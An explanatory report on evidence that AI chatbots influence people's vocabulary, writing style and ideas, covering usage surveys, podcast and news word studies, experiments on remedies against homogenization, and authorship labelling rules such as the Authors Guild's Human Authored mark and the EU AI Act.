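More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In the United States, 49% of adults have used a chatbot and 24% use one daily, as Good Morning America reports from a survey in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which presents the survey, found that 42% of adults search for information with chatbots and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. (Good Morning America gives such figures as shares of chatbot users, which would roughly halve the number of people involved.)

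For influence that leaves no text, the important distinction is between people who ask for text and people who ask for advice, information or ideas. The most detailed figures come from a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, which covered over 1.5 million messages from consumer accounts. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the main shares:

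| Type of request | Share of messages | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Not given |
| Seeking information | 24% | 14% |
| Writing | 24% | 36% |

The Hustle's *Most people use ChatGPT for ‘practical guidance’* reports that about two thirds of the writing requests were about existing text, such as editing or translating it. By that count, only about 8% of all messages asked ChatGPT to write new prose. Requests for creative ideas counted as guidance, so the essay writer's question about arguments for and against the closure would not have counted as writing.

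The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. Sherwood News reports that 49% were "asking" (seeking information or advice) and 40% were "doing" (requesting that ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task). In August 2026, OpenAI reported that "asking" was still the largest category outside work, while people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as elsewhere.

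Claude's users show a similar divide. Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by their main output. About a third mainly produced explanations, guidance or other conversational answers, and about another third produced documents or other written products. The shares varied with the purpose of the conversation.

| Purpose of the conversation | Produced a document or report | Produced an explanation |
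|---|---|---|
| Work | 20% | 9% |
| Coursework | 21% | 20% |
| Personal | 6% | 25% |

A further 22% of personal conversations produced recommendations.

These figures count messages rather than measure influence, so a request for a pancake recipe counts as much as a question about how to vote. A request for a finished report may also influence someone's ideas more than a question does, because the AI chooses the points as well as the words. Still, a large part of chatbot use produces answers that people read but never paste anywhere, and an estimate based on AI-written text would miss that use.

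Most experiments also give people much less exposure than regular users get. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Multiplying the effect of one ten-minute session by the number of users would assume that later conversations add nothing, while multiplying it by the number of conversations would assume that each adds as much as the first. Nobody has enough data on repeated use to choose between these assumptions.

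News makes up a smaller share of chatbot use. Press Gazette (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose worldwide from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but did not rise in Britain or the United States. Counting every ChatGPT user as exposed to political answers would greatly overestimate AI's influence on political opinion.

### What people would have read instead

People who stop using chatbots can still encounter AI-written text when they search. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above search results. AI may also have written the pages below those summaries.

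In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of the Pangram detector on 490,000 English-language web pages archived since 2021. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. That sample included many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, over a third showed such signs. AI text was most common on commercial sites. In early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu or .gov pages.

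The samples from before ChatGPT give a rough check on the detector. In 2021 and early 2022, when almost no pages could have contained chatbot text, it flagged about 1.1% of .com pages. If its false positive rate hasn't changed, false positives account for only about one of the nine percentage points in 2026.

These shares count every page equally, so an advertisement that nobody opens counts as much as an encyclopedia entry with a million readers. Pew Research Center also notes that sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented. Because the detector examines only prose, it can't show how many pages contain ideas that came from AI.

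The results affect how to read experiments that compare chatbots with web search. If people who search also read AI summaries and AI-written articles, the two groups could end up with the same opinions even though AI influenced both. Researchers could then correctly conclude that switching from search to a chatbot makes little difference, but they could not tell from the comparison what people would think in a world without AI.

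### AI-favoured words in the news

Language models overuse certain words, so researchers can track those words in large collections of text. Bestvater and colleagues found that words such as "delve" and "testament" more than doubled in frequency on web pages published since ChatGPT's release. But their sample includes pages that AI wrote, so the increase doesn't show that people changed how they write.

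*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) studied news writing. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini was given the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from before ChatGPT and completed them. Juzek compared the completions with the original second halves to find the words the model overused. In English, for example, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 completions, while journalists had used it in 16 of the original second halves. Juzek then compared how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024.

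These words became 15.1% more common on average. Over the same years, words that the model and the journalists used equally often became 4.5% less common. Subtracting one change from the other gives:

15.1 − (−4.5) = 19.6 percentage points

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in a comparison group to estimate how much the other group would have changed without AI. It is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful here. Many of the AI-favoured words were already becoming slightly more common before 2022, perhaps because they were in fashion, so 19.6 points probably overstates AI's effect.

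The changes also ranged from a rise of 88.9% in Romanian to a fall of 33.2% in Persian, with decreases in eight of the 34 languages. The mix of news sites differs from year to year, and the data don't show which site each sentence came from. Juzek therefore avoids strong causal claims. Even if AI caused the average increase, journalists may have pasted in sentences from a chatbot, started using words that chatbots use unusually often, or both.

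### AI-favoured words in speech

People can't paste a sentence into an unscripted conversation, so *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looked in podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The study has since grown to 824,634 episodes, published up to April 2026, that an audio classifier judged to be spontaneous. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so some scripted episodes probably remain.

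To estimate how common a word would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers combined the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They weighted these to match the word's use before ChatGPT's release, then compared the estimate with the word's actual use afterwards. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than estimated 13 to 18 months after the release (margin of error 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, with a slight decrease in sports podcasts.

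Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in the science and technology podcasts. The researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable rise. This is good evidence that the rise wasn't caused by a slow change in fashion. News events are also an unlikely cause. Words like "vaccine" rose and fell with the pandemic, but it's hard to think of an event that would make people say "meticulous" more often.

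An accompanying experiment showed how such a change could begin. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

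Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, reached a similar result with a much smaller collection of 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They used equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common, and the weighted average rise was about 23%. Synonyms of these words rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance.

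The detailed results are less convincing than the average. Only five of the 14 increases were statistically significant, and one of those was for "align", which may have risen partly because people had begun discussing whether AI systems are aligned with human values. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied over a quarter of all the words, so a change in his guests could affect the result. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift.

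Together, the podcast data and the experiment are good evidence that AI has changed how some people talk, but they don't show that anyone's opinions or ideas have changed. A speaker who says "delve into the budget" instead of "look into the budget" may be making the same point she would have made in 2021.

Vocabulary also becomes a worse indicator over time. The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In a sample covering all kinds of podcasts, its use by early 2026 was 35% below the level estimated for a world without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, and newer models also use it less. Other words, including "boast" and "showcase", stayed more common, so anyone who tracked only "delve" might wrongly conclude that AI's influence on speech had ended.

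### Does similar style mean similar thought?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, author's version; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) is the largest study of whether writing styles are converging. It examines how much writers differed in the complexity of their writing across more than 880,000 texts, and whether AI rewriting reduced those differences.

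One part of the study followed Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, text complexity varied less in all three, but the evidence that AI was responsible differs between them. Among the abstracts, variation was already falling before ChatGPT and then fell faster. In local news it dropped abruptly at the release, before many reporters could have adopted the tool, and the share of AI-written articles didn't predict the later changes. A new editing policy or a different mix of articles might explain that drop better.

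In the other part, an experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In most cases the variance in complexity fell significantly, by between 21% and 50%. Yet the meaning hardly changed, with the cosine similarity between original and rewritten texts above 0.95 in 87% of cases.

Texts can become much more alike in style and still tell different stories. This is strong evidence against treating a convergence in style as proof that people have started to think alike.

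The experiment doesn't show that people keep their own ideas when they use AI, because the models received finished texts whose writers had already decided what to say. Whole-text similarity can also miss a single lost argument, or a changed conclusion like those Abdulhai and colleagues found. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that the danger lies earlier, when people use AI to reason. It describes the models as "fluent co-reasoners" and warns that much of human cognition could move outside the individual mind. That may be right, but testing it requires evidence of what people thought before they asked for help, which polished texts can't provide.

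### Admission essays and grant proposals

Some documents show more of the writer's ideas, because the writer has to choose a subject as well as describe it. Moon and colleagues, for example, studied college applicants' personal statements, for which applicants decide which part of their lives to write about.

Applicants answer similar questions every year, which makes it easier to compare admissions essays from before and after ChatGPT. But other things change between years. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions but allowed colleges to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. This gave many American applicants the same new reason to write about race. Researchers could check how much this matters by repeating the analysis without essays on that subject.

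Grant proposals matter even more, because they help determine which research gets done. Researchers reported in 2026 that scientists who use AI write less distinctive proposals. But these scientists chose to use it, and someone short of time may both turn to a chatbot and propose a safe extension of earlier work. Following the same scientists before and after they start using AI would remove the effect of lasting differences between them, such as how adventurous they are, but not the effect of whatever made them start when they did, such as a tight deadline.

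If researchers identify AI users from their prose, a scientist who takes her research question from a chatbot but writes the proposal herself will count as a non-user. Her proposal would then make users and non-users look more alike than they are, so comparing the two groups could understate AI's influence on ideas.

### Learning from a ban or an outage

Sometimes a natural experiment occurs because an event takes a chatbot away from many people at once, for reasons unrelated to what they were writing. For instance, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023. Server failures also take chatbots offline.

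Suppose a country blocks all the main chatbots for a month and its neighbour doesn't. Researchers collect letters about traffic sent to newspapers in both countries and count how many mention air quality.

| | Month before the ban | Month of the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Neighbouring country | 38% | 37% | −1 point |

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all five points to the ban. But the share also fell by a point in the neighbouring country, so the difference-in-differences estimate is:

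(35 − 40) − (37 − 38) = −4 points

If this is right, access to chatbots had been raising the share of letters about air quality by four percentage points. Suppose a survey also shows that 25% of letter writers stopped consulting a chatbot because of the ban. The average effect on these writers would be 4 / 0.25, or 16 percentage points, provided the ban didn't affect what anyone else wrote.

This estimate needs large samples. With 1,000 letters in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 6 points, which is larger than the effect. With 10,000 in each, it would be about 1.9 points. These margins cover only chance differences between letters, and a news event in one of the countries could easily move the share by four points. For example, if smog covered the neighbour's capital during the ban, its newspapers would print many more letters about air quality and the estimate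 would be wrong. Researchers should therefore check that the share rose and fell together in the two countries in earlier months, and compare the country that had the ban with several others.

The ban could also change who writes, because people who find writing hard without AI might not send a letter. A sharp fall in the number of letters would be a warning sign of this.

People also copy one another. A reader who has never used a chatbot may have picked up the air-quality argument from a neighbour who has, and she'll keep repeating it during the ban. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study by Sourati and colleagues, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that even people who don't use AI have started to write more like it. If ideas spread this way too, a month-long ban will miss part of AI's influence, and so will a comparison of users with non-users. If AI changes users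 by five points, and non-users by two because they copy users, the groups will differ by only three.

Outages have the advantage of being unplanned, but many last only a few hours, so a letter writer may wait until the evening. People can also switch to a competitor when one company's chatbot fails, so the outage measures the effect of that chatbot rather than of AI in general. During a national ban, some people will get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

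A natural experiment may be most useful for checking a prediction. Suppose a randomized experiment had found that consulting a chatbot makes people 20 points more likely to mention air quality. If a quarter of letter writers lost access, the share mentioning it should fall by about 5 points. An observed fall of 4 points, with a margin of error of 1.9, would agree with that prediction. A fall of half a point would suggest that ordinary use has a smaller effect than the experiment found, or that the idea had already spread so widely that people kept mentioning it during a month without chatbots.

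## Reducing the influence and checking that the remedy works

If chatbots have narrowed the range of reasons residents give in their letters, teachers and software companies can still change how people use chatbots. Warnings did not protect writers from a biased autocomplete assistant, so researchers have mostly tried changing when the AI helps, what kind of help it gives and how it appears on screen.

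The experiments on these remedies didn't measure changes in people's views, so it is unknown whether any of the remedies protects those views. The table shows the experiments' results on framing and collective diversity.

| Remedy | Framing | Collective diversity | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think first, then consult the AI | More balanced arguments in one experiment | Higher in AI-written stories that a person had planned | More time |
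| An AI that asks questions | Not measured | Higher than when the AI rewrote people's ideas, but no higher than with a plain chatbot | More effort |
| Two assistants with different roles | Not measured | About the same as without AI | More people felt overwhelmed |
| Ideas from many AI personas | Not measured | About the same as without AI | Effect on quality unknown |
| A map of common AI answers | Not measured | Measured only for the AI's own text | Easy to misread |
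| Live feedback on similarity | Not measured | Not measured | Can encourage more reliance |
| Suggestions away from the cursor | Proposed, not tested | Proposed, not tested | Unknown |

### Thinking before consulting the AI

The simplest remedy is for people to write down their own ideas before opening the chatbot. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, for example that urine doesn't relieve jellyfish stings. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to save three ideas of their own before the AI panel would open.

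The people who came up with three ideas before using the AI ended up with ideas less like the AI's, scoring 0.65 on an index of shared words, compared with 0.90 for the rest. Part of this gap comes from the design, because those first three ideas couldn't have come from the AI. The people who thought first also listed more ideas (5.6 against 3.9), though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The variety of each person's ideas didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers didn't compare different people's ideas with one another. Thinking first took about two minutes (24%) longer. Because everyone eventually had access to the AI, the experiment can't show how much of the AI's influence the delay removed.

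Delaying access to AI can backfire when time is short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people play city council members deciding whether to accept a polluter's settlement offer. Participants read seven documents and wrote an essay explaining their decision. They could use GPT-4o for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essay score counted valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of their reliability, minus errors.

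With only ten minutes, people who had the AI early scored 3.8, compared with 2.75 for those without it. But with 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to write better essays. People who had the AI from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the AI late wrote less one-sided essays than those who had no AI, and made about as many arguments. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring framing. But it shows the benefit of consulting an AI late rather than never. It would be evidence that the delay itself helped only if the essays were also more balanced than those of people who had the AI throughout.

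Planning may be the best stage to do without AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared short stories produced through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. Some were made entirely by people, some entirely by GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest by the AI with a person in one role. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between stories on the same prompt, was 0.53 for the all-human stories and 0.19 for the all-AI ones. A human plan raised the final figure to 0.36 and a human draft to 0.28, while human reviews hardly helped (0.21). Before revision, the AI's drafts from human plans were about as varied as the human drafts, but the AI's revisions removed more of the variety from the human drafts.

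People who did the revising raised diversity to 0.40, but readers rated their stories 4.5 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 5.1 for the all-AI stories. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. With about 24 chains in each condition, the experiment could have missed a fairly large loss of quality. The experiment also concerns AI prose, whereas the essay writer types her own. Dong and Yakura studied a case closer to hers and found that metaphors stayed varied when people wrote them before getting AI help.

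### Asking questions instead of offering ideas

An assistant could also ask the essay writer what worries her about the closure instead of listing arguments. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 486 people who invented new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone and some used an ordinary GPT-4.1 chatbot. For others, GPT-4.1 rewrote a short idea, suggested improvements to it or asked questions about it. Four people who worked in innovation at a car manufacturer rated the results.

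| Condition | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (out of 7) | Mental workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| AI rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| AI made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

When the AI asked questions, people produced better ideas than when they worked alone, and more varied ideas than when the AI rewrote them. Answering the questions took about as much effort as working alone. In a sample of 20 conversations where the AI rewrote the idea, 90% of participants simply accepted its version.

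The experiments don't show whether the questions themselves preserved variety, because the questioning assistant also supplied facts and analogies from other fields. The ordinary chatbot kept ideas just as varied as the questioning assistant did in the first experiment, and more varied in the second, in which 640 people invented products for students. In the second experiment, suggestions also kept ideas more varied than a single rewrite did, and the advantage of questions over rewriting was about half as large as in the first (d = 0.39 instead of 0.76).

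A question can also introduce a topic. If a chatbot asks how shops would get their deliveries, the essay writer may write about lost trade just as she would have after reading an argument about it. Maier and colleagues didn't measure views or framing. A researcher could measure them by assigning the topics of the questions at random and checking whether those topics appear in the text people write themselves.

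### Using several assistants or personas

If many people get similar ideas because they consult the same assistant, giving them different assistants might help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* reports an experiment in which 247 people wrote two short essays alone, with one model (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with both models at once. The two models had different jobs. For an argumentative essay, for example, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence.

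The average similarity of the essays' main points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one and two assistants narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065), so the benefit of the second is still uncertain. It is also unclear whether any benefit came from using two models or from giving them different roles.

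Both kinds of help improved the essays by about a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale. GPT-5.2 graded the essays despite having been one of the assistants, but its scores agreed fairly well with human raters' scores on a sample. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants, and one person found it distracting when suggestions from both appeared.

A single model can also write as several characters. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, had OpenAI models invent ten personas with different backgrounds and tastes and write 30 story plots as each one. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 83 out of 100, compared with 91 for plots from the generic prompt in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Participants then wrote their own stories. Some wrote alone, some could see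 one randomly chosen plot, and others could see up to five.

The 97 stories showed no sign of homogenization. Similarity to the group's centre was 90.6 for people working alone, 90.1 for those offered one plot and 90.2 for those offered up to five. Given the margin of error, offering one plot could have raised similarity by up to about half a point, less than the 0.87 points that Doshi and Hauser found. However, no group in the experiment got plots from the generic prompt, so the contrast with their result depends on comparing different participants in different years. Nobody rated the quality of the stories.

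For this to work in a population, different people have to see different ideas. A chatbot that gave every resident the same list of ten perspectives could leave their letters as alike as before.

### Changing what appears on the screen

Writers usually can't tell whether thousands of others have received the same AI suggestion. In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a tool that asks a small model the same question 12 times and maps the answers by meaning. A yellow zone marks where the answers cluster, and a slider makes the model generate text further from it.

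Before the researchers explained the map, only four of 16 participants understood that the yellow zone marked the most common ideas. Six thought it marked the best answers, so they might have steered towards it. A label such as "common" might fix this. The participants compared AI-written texts but didn't use the tool to write their own, so the study doesn't show whether it makes people's own ideas more varied.

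Welzel and Vincent instead tried an editor with live feedback. Writers pasted in any AI text they had consulted, and bars beside their draft showed how similar it was to that text. Only four students tested the editor. One tried to push the bars down, while another decided from them that relying more on the AI would be fine. A writer can also lower the measured similarity in wording by replacing words while keeping the AI's argument. The test shows that such feedback can make people more aware of borrowing, but it provides no evidence that the feedback protects their ideas from the AI's influence.

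Another proposal is to move suggestions away from the cursor if they might change the writer's topic or position. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing these less often, in a sidebar, and completing sentences at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a less intrusive design, in which a small tag appears when the writer pauses and fades if she ignores it. If she clicks it, she sees a question and a comment on what she seems to be doing.

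Showing AI suggestions in a sidebar is unlikely to prevent influence on its own. In Welzel and Vincent's main experiment, the AI's answer was in a panel beside the editor, and people's texts still became more like it. Comparing the same suggestions in the sidebar and in the editor would show whether the sidebar reduces the influence.

### Why people may refuse a remedy

A remedy can help the group while making each person's work harder or less successful. In Maier's first experiment, the ideas GPT-4.1 rewrote got the highest quality ratings and were the least varied. Someone trying to win a competition would have little reason to choose the questions, which took much more effort and didn't lead to higher ratings. Doshi and Hauser's writers got better ratings with AI ideas, so they had a similar incentive to use them.

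Ratings also do little to help the writer notice repetition. Terwiesch and colleagues found that human judges considered GPT-4's product ideas only slightly less novel than the students'. They also cite research showing that people tend to stay with familiar approaches unless they have an incentive to explore. A council could provide that incentive by publishing the problems it already knows about and asking residents for others.

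A remedy can help a lot even if many people refuse it. In the earlier model of residents' letters, a chatbot that 90% of residents use raises average similarity by 0.081. If half of those users adopt a remedy that makes their letters as varied as non-users', 45% of residents still write the more similar letters. The increase is then 0.10 × 0.45², or 0.020, which is three quarters smaller.

### How a remedy can seem to work

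Suppose a company adds a setting that steers its chatbot away from common answers, and tests it on letters about closing the town centre. The results below are invented.

| Group | Average similarity | Letters about the closure | Distinct relevant reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 96% | 12 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.50 | 98% | 6 |
| Chatbot with the new setting | 0.39 | 61% | 5 |

Many of the letters written with this setting are now about something else, such as ferry prices in another county, and the council learns of fewer problems than it did from the ordinary chatbot's users. If we measured only similarity, we would conclude that the setting had completely reversed the homogenization.

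Khan and Wester saw an extreme version of this when they tested the parts of their system separately. One part raised the originality score, which measures distance from the model's usual answers, by an average of 0.43, but used alone it produced gibberish. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is to a language model, rose from 4.5 to about 54,000. Adding controls on fluency solved most of the problem, and participants rated the complete system's text as more coherent than the model's ordinary output.

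Some errors in interpreting diversity are easy to miss. Maier and colleagues suggest that people using the ordinary chatbot may have had such varied ideas partly because some ignored the limits of the task. In the all-AI chains that Li and colleagues studied, measured diversity rose slightly during revision, although the AI mostly reworded and elaborated on unchanged plots.

The reference point matters too. Maier and colleagues also found that questions moved people's ideas further from the centre of the group's first ideas. But if everyone had started with different uses for a car camera and ended with home security, their ideas might all have moved away from the old centre while becoming more alike. The researchers' main measure avoids this problem by comparing the final ideas with one another.

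### A procedure for checking a remedy

A fair test has five steps.

1. Choose the main outcome and how to measure it before collecting any data. If a useless remedy is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.
2. Randomly assign people to work without AI, with an ordinary AI or with an AI that includes the remedy. Without the first group, researchers can't tell how much influence remains, and without the second they can't tell whether there was a problem to fix.
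3. Have judges who don't know the groups rate quality and relevance, and count the distinct ideas that meet a minimum standard.
4. Record time, effort and dropout, and keep people who ignore the remedy in their assigned group.
5. Give everyone a new task without AI some weeks later.

The delayed test matters because a remedy may create a new habit. In the earlier experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who had seen an AI's list of brainstorming strategies later came up with less original ideas on their own. An assistant that always asks the same five questions might have a similar effect.

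Such a test needs many participants. A remedy that removed half of the average convergence in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis would have an effect of d = 0.167. Researchers would need about 570 people in each group to detect it reliably, and the groups in the experiment with two assistants averaged about 80 people.

### When remedies conflict

Making an assistant neutral might stop it from pushing people towards one side, but it might also make their views milder. Suppose that without AI, Ana would rate the closure at 2 and Ewa at 8. After a chatbot gives them the same balanced list of arguments, they answer 4 and 6. The average is still 5, but both views have moved towards the middle.

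Nobody has tested this directly. The increase in neutral essays among heavy users of GPT-4o mini is only weak evidence for it. Testing it would require measuring the spread of opinions as well as the average, and asking people whether their final rating reflects what they think.

Balance isn't always an improvement. Zhi and colleagues used a measure of one-sidedness that scores an essay with three arguments on each side better than one with five on one side and one on the other. That makes sense for a council member weighing a legal settlement, but a resident who can't walk from the bus stop to the chemist may have considered the other side and still have good reason to write a one-sided letter.

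Protecting people's own ideas can also protect their mistakes. If the essay writer wrongly believes that the closure would end the bus service, writing her argument first may make her more attached to that belief. She could write her reasons first and then ask the chatbot only to check the facts, which would let it correct the mistake without giving her new arguments.

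## Judging rules that depend on who wrote the text

Publishers, conferences and governments have mostly made rules about where a text came from, rather than trying to change how people use chatbots. Suppose the essay writer expands her 1,200-word essay into a short book about the town centre. She typed every sentence, but her first two arguments came from a chatbot. The rules differ on whether she may call the book human-made and whether she has to mention the chatbot.

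### The Human Authored mark

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for writers in the United States, introduced a "Human Authored" logo that members could print on their books. The Guild said readers have a right to know whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and that writers should be able to set their work apart. The logo allowed "minimal, trivial uses" of AI, and the Guild counted brainstorming among these in its statement in Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025).

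About a year later the Authors Guild opened the scheme to any author with a book published in the United States and expressly allowed outlining too. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* called the exceptions "a little disappointing", and authors complained to the Guild. The Guild responded with *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, which was online by 6 May 2026. It accepted that "brainstorming" and "outlining" could cover AI help so detailed that it replaces the author's creativity, and removed both words from the definition.

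| Date | Wording on the text | Wording on ideas |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | People wrote it, apart from a trifling amount | Using AI "for research or brainstorming" doesn't disqualify a book |
| Early 2026 | The same | Nor does using it for "researching, brainstorming, outlining, or any purposes other than generating text" |
| Since spring 2026 | "fully authored by one or more human beings and not generated by GAI" (generative AI), apart from a trifling amount | None |

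The Guild removed a permission but didn't add a ban. Its definition still concerns only the text, so the essay writer's book would meet it. However, the *Human Authored FAQ* says that authors may outline and brainstorm with AI "only at a very high level", and that using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the "spirit" of the mark, even if none of the AI's text appears in the book. Authors sign a contract promising that their book fits the definition. A novelist who took her plot from a chatbot but wrote every sentence herself has arguably kept that promise, and it isn't clear what the Guild could do.

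Some of the Guild's other advice makes such books more likely. The Guild published *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* in spring 2026, after the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of the novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI text. It advised authors to rewrite any ideas they take from an AI in their own voice. It also told them to disclose AI-generated plots and characters to their publishers, so a publisher may know that a plot came from an AI while a reader who sees the logo doesn't.

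The mark has spread to other countries, where its terms differ. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that over 1,400 authors had joined the British scheme by September 2026. Canada's scheme opened in November 2026, and The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists brainstorming and outlining as acceptable uses of AI. Someone who sees "Human Authored" on an American novel and a Canadian one could easily assume it means the same thing on both.

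The Guild does not check the manuscripts. It says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, so it relies on signed promises, identity checks and the threat of damages. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman objected in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that certification means little without independent verification. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that most authors are honest and that few would risk a liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An organiser of the Canadian scheme, writing as The Book (and Bird) Room (2026) in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, complained that critics mostly want absolute proof.

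Rasenberger's argument is stronger for prose than for ideas. An author knows whether she pasted in a chapter, but a week later she may honestly misremember whether she or the AI thought of the plot twist, and the threat of damages won't help her remember. Checking the manuscript wouldn't show whose idea it was either. Friedman mentions a competing service, Verify My Writing, which awards its seal to texts that score at least 95 out of 100 on Pangram, and the essay writer's book would probably pass.

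### Copyright and labelling laws

The Guild meant its definition to match American copyright practice. In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that AI output can be copyrighted only if a person determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) explains that an author who uses AI as a "brainstorming tool" or for a preliminary outline can still own what she then writes. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Generative AI Outputs* interprets the report the same way.

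This follows from an old principle that copyright protects the expression of ideas but not the ideas themselves. A friend who had suggested the air-quality argument would have no claim to the essay. The Copyright Office therefore had no reason to work out how far a chatbot influenced an author's thinking.

The same test works less well for the Guild's mark. Copyright determines who may copy the sentences, so it makes sense to ask where the sentences came from. But someone who buys a novel to learn what another person imagined probably also cares who came up with the plot.

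In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although an amendment gave companies a few more months to add marks to the output of systems already on the market. The article contains several duties:

- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them.
- Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must label it.
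- Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot.

The second duty has a large exception for text. It concerns content without human review or editorial control, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026), so a newspaper could print an AI-written op-ed without a label if an editor reviewed it and the paper took responsibility for it. The essay writer's own article would need no label in any case. The third duty applies when she consults the chatbot, but it only gives her information she already has.

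In *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission introduced a code with practical steps for meeting these duties. The code is voluntary, but in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. The law firm describes the risks the code addresses as deception and a loss of trust in public information.

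California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. It requires providers of large generative AI systems to offer a free detection tool and to put marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce. Lawmakers delayed its start from January to August 2026. It doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to the essay, whoever wrote it.

### Rules that cover ideas

Researchers get credit for ideas, so some academic rules go further. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a section on AI use. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires disclosure if AI helped to "propose or refine hypotheses", design experiments or interpret results, but only recommends disclosure for drafting parts of the paper. ICLR is therefore stricter about some AI ideas than about AI prose, which is the reverse of the Guild's definition.

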